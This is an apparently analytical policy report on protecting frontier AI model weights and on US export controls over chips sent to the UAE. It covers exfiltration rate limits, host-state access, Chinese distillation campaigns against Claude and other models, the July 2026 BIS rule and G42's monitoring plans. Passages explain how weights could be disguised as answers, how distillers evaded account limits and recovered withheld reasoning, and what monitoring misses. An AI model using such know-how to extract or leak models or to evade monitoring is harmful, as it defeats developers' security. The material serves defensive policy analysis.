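A thief who needed 22 hours to copy the weights could finish over a weekend, before anyone looked at the logs. If the theft took 93 days, the security team would have time to notice, and the model would be a little out of date by the time the last piece arrived. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if an attacker controls every server behind it and nobody detects the theft.

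A limit on outgoing data also restricts legitimate answers. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so 1 megabit a second carries some 31,000 tokens, enough to serve about 600 people at 50 tokens a second each. A research team could work within that limit, but a commercial data centre couldn't. One with 10,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would need to send out 320 megabits a second. At that speed, a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in about seven hours.

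A limit on outgoing data that is high enough for customers would therefore do little to stop a thief who could disguise weights as answers. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such limits work only if the model is much larger than the data that needs to leave. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about them. Some called the limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate users.

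The company can set a separate limit for each rack. In this example, a rack of 72 chips needs only about 2.3 megabits a second, and at that rate stealing the weights from one rack would take 40 days. A thief who controlled many racks could go faster. The company can also check that the answers leaving the building are ones the model would really have given. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such checks to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

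A network limit can't stop someone from walking out with a drive. The engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 carried 80 terabytes on 60 hard drives, an average of about 1.3 terabytes each, which is more than enough to hold this entire model. The SL5 draft therefore combines its network limit with locked double doors, a ban on wireless devices and a rule that at least two authorised people must always be present.

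### When the building is in Abu Dhabi

The host state can get much closer to the hardware than a foreign spy could in Virginia. Emirati officials could enter with a court order, a security decree or the permission of the owner, which for some of the buildings is G42's subsidiary Khazna. They could take a running server away, or bring equipment in and work on it for weeks. Commercial confidential computing is not designed to stop this kind of attack, so it protects a developer better against a dishonest administrator than against a government that controls the building.

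Encrypting the weights still makes seizing the servers less useful. A server loses the readable weights in its memory soon after someone cuts the power, and the developer can refuse to send the key again. Officials who confiscated the drives would have only encrypted data. To get the readable weights, they would need specialists who could attack the chips while the server was running, without setting off an alarm that the developer could see from abroad.

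RAND says its analysis mostly concerns foreign spies, and warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" guarding weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power for cyber or physical operations at home. RAND names no country, but the description fits the UAE, whose authorities reportedly used a system built by DarkMatter to spy on their opponents. An American model would reach China this way only if the Emirati state copied it and passed it on, and no public evidence shows that it has done either. China could also try to recruit Emirati officials or local staff without the government's knowledge.

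Staff vetting is a problem everywhere, and nationality is only a small part of it. The SL5 draft describes five tiers of checks, the highest of which includes interviews with the candidate and people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough even in the United States, and suggest that it may need the government's help. In Abu Dhabi, an American company would need that help from the Emirati government, which is one of the parties it is guarding against.

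Someone also has to respond when an alarm goes off. The SL5 draft borrows its building rules from those for American intelligence facilities, which require guards to arrive within 5 minutes if secret material is lying open and within 15 if it is locked away. Guards hired by Microsoft could do that in Abu Dhabi, but if the intruders were Emirati police, the guards could do little except report them. In a war, a missile strike can also disable a building's doors and cameras and bring in unvetted rescue crews.

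Inspection can make up for some of this if American experts can arrive unannounced, open the racks and compare the hardware with its records. They would need Emirati consent and a standard to inspect against. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of gaps in existing standards, treats frontier data centres as a distinct class because they concentrate so much value in one place. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July, contains a first draft of guidance for the American standards agency NIST. It offers basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary. An inspector could already use the older NIST catalogue from which G42 took more than 100 controls, but the SL5 draft builds on the same catalogue, so data centres that use it can have very different levels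 of security.

### Risks that are the same in Virginia

Moving a data centre from the Gulf back to the United States would do almost nothing to prevent most of the attacks on RAND's list. A hacker in Beijing can reach a server in Virginia about as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Data centres in both places probably run much of the same software on the same chips, so a hidden flaw in the software or the chips would expose both. An engineer with legitimate access can steal from a company anywhere, as Ding did when he copied Google's files in California.

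A foreign site can still add a lot to the total risk, because a thief needs to succeed only once, at whichever site is easiest. Suppose a developer keeps copies at ten American sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent. An equally safe eleventh site raises it to 10.5 per cent, but one with a 5 per cent chance raises it to 14.1 per cent, adding nearly half as much risk as the other ten combined. These figures are invented, and real thefts would not be fully independent.

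The developer can keep its best unreleased model in the United States and install in Abu Dhabi only models that it already sells to the public. Users in the UAE could still reach the unreleased model over the network with a delay of a fraction of a second, though some government customers would object to sending their data abroad.

A commercial data centre in the Gulf is unlikely to reach SL5. The Task Force's design allows no outside network connections, and RAND's design restricts them so tightly that a data centre built to it would be of little use to ordinary businesses. A well-run site could probably reach SL3 and add some SL4 measures, such as encrypting data while it is being processed. The leading laboratories aim for roughly the same level of security at home, but a Gulf site would have the added risk that the host government can physically enter it.

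### Distillation on an industrial scale

Someone can distil a model, by training another one on its answers, without entering the data centre where its weights are stored. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly broke the developers' terms of use by going through "transfer stations", resellers that hide the customer's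 identity and location.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for the campaigns it had found against its own models. The daily averages follow from its totals:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
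| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds. An honest customer's coding software could match that rate, so limiting each account's use, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards, does little against a customer with thousands of accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

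Much of the effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. Anthropic withholds the raw version to make distillation harder, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover some of it. Both also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, thought they were using Moonshot's model to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. Someone in the Chinese military thus apparently used an American model without anyone stealing weights or renting a chip. But this user had chosen a Chinese model, so the case doesn't show that they needed an American one.

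Anthropic can see its own traffic and says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence. It also competes with these companies, and outsiders can't examine its logs. The agencies' advisory may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares such findings with the authorities.

The advisory is also careless about dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after the first versions of R1 and V3. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' work, not just a supplement. The campaigns show how much the companies wanted the answers, but they don't establish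 how far those answers improved the companies' models.

China rejected the accusations the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The reply came ahead of planned talks, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

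The two governments disagree less about the technique than this suggests, since the advisory itself calls distillation legitimate and useful. The United States objects to how the companies got the answers. Using a stolen credit card is a crime in most places, whatever the buyer does with the purchase. Training a model on honestly obtained answers is much harder to condemn legally, even if it breaks the terms of use.

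### How far this weakens the case against foreign sites

For models that anyone can use, distillation considerably weakens the case for banning American data centres from the Gulf. A ban would not have prevented any of these campaigns. Most of the 5,380 accounts in one network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Chinese companies would also gain less from stealing a public model's weights from Abu Dhabi if they can already obtain many of its abilities through its answers.

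Stealing the weights would still gain them something, because they would get the whole model at once. A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer managed to collect, and training it takes chips, which China lacks. The provider can also disrupt distillation while it is happening, but it can't degrade a stolen copy. The agencies recommend blocking suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive, and Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to extract the hacking abilities of its Fable model after safeguards made the results worse.

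Safety features make less of a difference, because a thief can train a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests and a distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can still gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even from answers that say little about those subjects.

Distillation hardly weakens the case for protecting unreleased models. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public. A Chinese company that can't query a model can't distill it, so it has to steal the weights or recruit someone with access. Putting such a model in Abu Dhabi would therefore risk giving China capabilities that it couldn't easily get by querying the model from elsewhere.

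A reseller in the Gulf could still be another route for distillation, because the developer might see only the reseller's single large account. The agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, because a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each. An American developer could sign a contract requiring Core42 or any other Emirati reseller to share its records, and stop supplying the reseller if it didn't.

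## The Abu Dhabi AI campus and the US rule of July 2026

Almost every risk described so far arises at the campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. American companies plan to run their models there, G42 will own chips and rent them out, and the UAE will have to recruit many of the engineers from abroad. Until July 2026, the US government controlled the chips entering the country mainly by licensing individual sales, but it now relies mostly on a list of approved companies.

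### A campus reserved for approved companies

When the two governments unveiled the campus in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the computing power was for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. A Chinese company could therefore use it only as a customer of one of these companies, openly or under another name. The governments promised to work together on know-your-customer checks.

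The two governments published very little else about the terms. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, they promised to meet "robust US security standards" without listing any, and agreed to set up a working group within 30 days. The framework does not specify the number of chips. Press reports at the time put it at up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that ratio, the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years' supply at the maximum reported rate.

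G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington, named Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners and said the campus would have 200 megawatts in 2026.

The Commerce Department expects the campus to serve people within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half the world's population, with little delay. To answer their questions from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to keep working copies of its models' weights on servers there. Microsoft already keeps such copies in its own Emirati data centres, from which it offers OpenAI's models. But OpenAI can choose which models to run in Abu Dhabi, and few users would notice the delay if it kept its most sensitive ones in the United States.

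### Waiting for the chips

The Commerce Department did not approve any Blackwell chips for G42 until November 2025, six months after the announcement. Concern about China explains only part of the delay. The State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated the intelligence agencies' warnings about the UAE's relationship with Beijing. But according to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly also held back sales until the UAE kept its promises to invest in the United States.

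In October, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) described G42's response to reports that Washington had left it out of the first licences, which went to a limited set of other companies. A spokesperson said that G42 had "gold-standard" security and could safely own the most advanced chips as well as house them. Owning the chips is the bigger responsibility, because the owner of the servers decides who can use them. G42 would make that decision for any servers it owned. If Microsoft owns the servers in a building that G42 built, the decision is Microsoft's, and American officials can punish it at home for a bad one.

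The November approval let G42 buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the news site Times of AI, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, received a similar approval. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 (2025) said it would keep the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls approved under Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidelines.

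G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, so it got about a third of one year's request. On the assumptions used earlier for Chinese rentals, 35,000 chips could still perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly as many as the cluster that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia could perform. G42 waited six months and accepted security conditions for its chips, while ByteDance's Malaysian supplier did not need a licence.

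The first batch of chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The ambassador gave no number, and Just Security reported that G42 had received nothing more before the rules changed in July. The embassy also raised its forecast for the campus's capacity in 2026 from 200 to 500 megawatts. At Just Security's ratio, 500 megawatts would take 175,000 Blackwell chips, five times as many as G42's approval covered. Unless some of that capacity will stand empty at first, most of it must be for American companies' chips or for chips that G42 bought after July.

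The war with Iran may change what G42 builds. Before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the two years usual in the United States. An article in Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs and war insurance would make such a centre less profitable than an American one. If the Emiratis also spread the campus over several sites, as officials have considered, a single missile attack could destroy less of it, but inspectors would have more buildings to visit.

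### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and into A:5, the group of favoured partners. This would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, which BIS enforces only for certain country groups and for companies with Chinese parents. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and made an exception for the names on a new list in the Federal Register:

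- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

A seller can ship any number of chips without a licence, but only if the company that receives them and every end user are on the list. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that is not on the list.

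Washington had earlier tied the chips to good security. After a meeting of the two countries' working group in March, the State Department spoke of continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But in July BIS attached no such condition to G42's place on the list. Other companies applying to join must show their "compliance capabilities and track record". The commerce secretary decides on each application within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences, has no stated role.

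The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS said the two companies would have to reapply if they did not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that BIS did not define the phrase. The approval for the Emirati government, including the armed forces, has no expiry date. Critics have paid less attention to this approval, even though the Emirati and Chinese air forces have trained together.

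The legal basis is also rather odd. BIS kept the licence requirement for the most powerful chips by relying on a worldwide requirement from the diffusion rule of January 2025, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Fourteen months before BIS did so, the Commerce Department had said it would rescind the diffusion rule. For weaker chips, BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation by name. If the department rescinded the diffusion rule and restored the old text, an unlisted Emirati company would need a licence for the weaker chips but not for the strongest ones. BIS would surely notice and add the UAE to the text on the strongest chips, which does not name it now.

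BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the UAE's new status by its military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would invest in American data centres to match its own. BIS expected the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. The saving is trivial, and each application removed had given officials a chance to ask questions and set conditions.

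### Four buyers

Suppose that four buyers each want to use 5,000 B200 chips in Abu Dhabi in December 2026.

G42 can order them without a licence for its own use, but it needs one to pass them on to an unlisted company, even within the UAE. BIS approved all the subsidiaries of the American companies but named only two of G42's, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42, so Khazna and Presight, which are also part of the group, would probably need their own licences. A shipment on 7 April 2027 will need a licence unless BIS has extended G42's approval.

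An Emirati bank that wants its own cluster still needs a licence, as it did before July. The telecoms company e& needs one too, because the government's approval doesn't cover state-owned companies. Either could ask BIS to add it to the list, but renting the same amount of computing from G42 or Microsoft would be simpler.

The Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence because it isn't on the list, and would need one anyway because its parent is headquartered in China. BIS had confirmed the rule on Chinese parents less than six weeks before it upgraded the UAE, and wrote in July that a place on the list does not override the controls on particular users and uses. BIS would probably refuse the subsidiary a licence. G42 also could not legally order the chips and pass them to the subsidiary.

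A Chinese company that rents the 5,000 chips from G42 and logs in from Shanghai probably doesn't need to be on the list. This is the hardest case, because G42 receives the chips and is on the list, but every end user has to be on it too. The export regulations define an end user as someone abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item (BIS). The Chinese company uses the chips but never receives them, and BIS has long held that renting computing capacity is not an export. If every cloud customer counted as an end user, G42 would need a licence before it could serve an Emirati hospital, which can't be what BIS intended.

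It isn't quite certain, though, because BIS has sometimes treated a new cloud customer as a new user of the chips. Its May 2025 guidance on military uses warned that a cloud provider may be making a "transfer", which can require a licence, if it lets someone use its existing chips to train a model for a Chinese company (BIS, 2025). But the guidance applies only if the provider knows of the military purpose. Knowledge includes being aware that such a purpose is highly probable, and a provider may not avoid it by refusing to ask. A Chinese company training a shopping assistant would still have been free to rent the chips.

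The November 2026 rule on remote access changed that. The 5,000 chips are 15 times what a data centre may supply to Chinese companies without a licence. Being on the list does not override controls on use, so G42 would apparently need a licence before accepting this customer.

### Did the limits on Chinese customers lapse?

In the summer of 2026, Just Security argued that the July rule removed the limits on China's remote access to Emirati data centres, because Washington had imposed those limits through licences that no longer applied. *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, quoted a similar warning from Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House. He called the UAE's future computing hub "a back door for China" and said the sales would worsen the US chip shortage.

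Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of this commentary "inaccurate" and said that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule's wording partly supports him. Chinese subsidiaries still can't buy the chips, sales for Chinese military intelligence still need a licence, and unlisted Emirati companies must still accept any conditions BIS attaches. The list covers only what companies receive in the UAE, so Just Security overstated the change when it wrote that G42 could now build some of the world's biggest data centres "at home and abroad" without the old security conditions.

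But the critics were right on the main point in July. The remaining controls targeted Chinese buyers and military uses, so they did not cover a Chinese company renting chips for ordinary commercial work. Only a licence condition could have stopped G42 from accepting such a customer. Under the regulations, licence conditions generally end once the same goods no longer need a licence, so the conditions on the chips G42 already had probably lapsed too.

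The gap lasted 132 days, from 10 July to 19 November. Nobody has reported that a Chinese company used it. G42 had few Blackwell chips at the start, still had its agreement with Microsoft, and was trying to persuade Washington to extend its approval beyond April. The November rule closed most of the gap for large rentals. But it covers only who uses the computing power, and did not restore the licences' other conditions, such as inspections, computer security monitoring and a duty to report breaches, which had also helped to protect model weights.

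Just Security found no new security promise that the UAE had made in return for its status. The UAE did sign the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, an American-led statement against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The United States and eight other countries also signed, including Israel and Qatar. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) described the two countries' participation as an effort to blunt China's edge in technology. Having the UAE on record is useful, but a declaration does not replace the inspections and reports that a licence could require.

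American officials have also defended the UAE's conduct so far. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China when they were raised. He said such concerns applied to a "vast majority of US partners", including Canada. This fits what the CIA officer Jonny Gannon reportedly saw at G42 in 2023, when problems went away after American officials pointed them out, but it also means that American officials have to find the problems first.

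### What G42's monitoring could show

Since July, outsiders have depended more on what G42 chooses to reveal. In February 2026 the company had announced what it called an assurance framework, stating an "intent to develop and implement" a common operating picture, a continuous record of where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also planned to use cryptography to track how its clusters are used. Existing controls, such as staff screening, access limits and logging, would continue in the Regulated Technology Environment.

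The system was still at an early stage when Washington began to praise it. At a congressional hearing the next day, Helberg called it a pilot for a possible model and said it would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In its account of the March meeting, the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as operational but said that G42 and its American partners were only "exploring" the common operating picture. The UAE Embassy later wrote that G42 was piloting it. These descriptions suggest that G42 is making progress, but none includes test results.

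G42 did not explain how it would check where a chip is. One established method is to send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another machine cannot reply in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is some 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a message from a server in Abu Dhabi to a chip in Shenzhen and the chip's reply would take at least 60 milliseconds in total. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server.

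A chip that someone has unplugged cannot answer at all, and an inspector has to find out whether it is broken or gone. The method is therefore good at raising an alarm about smuggling, but a Chinese customer's use of the chips in Abu Dhabi would not set it off. For that, G42 needs to monitor the customers:

| Question | What monitoring could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still there? | Which chips answer, and roughly from where | Why a silent chip is silent |
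| Who is using them? | The account, its declared owner and where it logs in from | A Chinese owner behind a front company |
| How much are they doing? | Chips used, hours and volume of answers | Several accounts working for one customer |
| What are they doing? | Whether the pattern looks like training or like answering questions | Whether a model is for civilian or military use |
| Is someone stealing weights? | Unusual copying or outgoing traffic, if G42 records it | A slow theft disguised as normal answers |

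According to the embassy, Helberg said that G42 would "track every token on their cluster". In AI, a token is usually a piece of text that a model reads or writes, but in cryptography it can be a digital pass that permits an action. G42's announcement does not make clear which meaning applies. Counting pieces of text would show how much a customer used a model and might expose someone trying to distil it. Digital passes would stop a program from running until the system had approved its account. Neither method would reveal who really owned the account, which is the main difficulty with disguised Chinese customers.

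It also matters who gets the data. G42 offered "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed to a quarterly meeting. Helberg told Congress that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". The embassy promised real-time visibility to "US partners", who might be officials or companies such as Microsoft. If G42 collects the records and passes on a summary, officials have to trust the company that the system is meant to check. G42 couldn't easily alter records that each chip signed and sent straight to an office in Washington, but Washington would then learn a good deal about the activity of Emirati banks and ministries, which the UAE may not want.

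G42 adopted these measures voluntarily, so it can presumably drop them. It has little reason to do that before April 2027, when it needs BIS to extend its approval. Morgan Lewis expects the controls that Emirati companies adopted for earlier licences to influence what Washington asks of other companies in the region. BIS could also make those controls binding on G42 by writing them into the extension, along with a right to see the raw records. The extension is probably the best opportunity BIS will have to impose such terms.

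### Would an American G42 be easier to inspect?

According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mainly American owners. BIS has not defined "US company", so G42 might qualify as one by registering a new parent in Delaware, selling most of its shares to Americans, or moving its headquarters and management to the United States. These changes would have quite different effects.

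Registering G42 in the United States would bring it more fully under American law. Courts could order it to hand over customer records, even those kept in Abu Dhabi, and prosecutors could pursue its American assets. The restrictions on what US persons may do to help Chinese military intelligence would apply to the company itself, whatever equipment it used. But Emirati law might forbid G42 to release some records, and others might be unreadable, since Core42 sells encryption designed to keep foreign governments from reading Emirati data.

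American shareholders would add only limited protection. If Sheikh Tahnoon kept 49 per cent and hundreds of American funds shared the rest, he could still have the most influence. The funds would also want G42 to rent out as many chips as possible. Directors who answer to American investors might insist on better audits, but so far only ownership is reportedly on offer. Brad Smith of Microsoft has sat on G42's board without being able to outvote the sheikh.

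Neither change would let an American inspector into a building in Abu Dhabi without the host's permission. The embassy cites GlobalFoundries as a reason to trust the UAE. The chipmaker has Emirati backing and has made classified chips for the American military for over 15 years. It is a good precedent for Emirati investment, but the factories are in New York and Vermont, where American officials can enforce their own rules. G42 would be an American-owned company in a country where American officials can't enforce those rules.

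A right to inspect customer records unannounced would do more to keep Chinese customers out than a change of owners. BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but the country is one of the world's busiest trading hubs, so the officer has much other work. American ownership would be most useful for enforcing inspections, because G42's parent could face penalties in the United States if its staff in Abu Dhabi turned the inspector away. American ownership alone might even reduce scrutiny. If BIS moved G42 to the part of the list for American companies, all of G42's subsidiaries could receive chips without a licence, and the approval would no longer expire.

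### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

BIS, which will decide what counts as an American company, answers to a president whose family has done business with G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. Before Washington approved G42's chips in November 2025, Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee argue that the administration has since taken steps to benefit the UAE despite serious national security concerns. The White House and the cryptocurrency company have denied any connection between the investment and the chips. The administration also has public reasons for its policy, including the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, and Just Security says only that the family's financial ties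 "may also have helped". The order of events does not prove that Tahnoon's investment influenced policy, but the investment gives people a reason to doubt decisions that rest on officials' discretion. BIS could address some of that doubt by publishing the terms on which it extends G42's approval.
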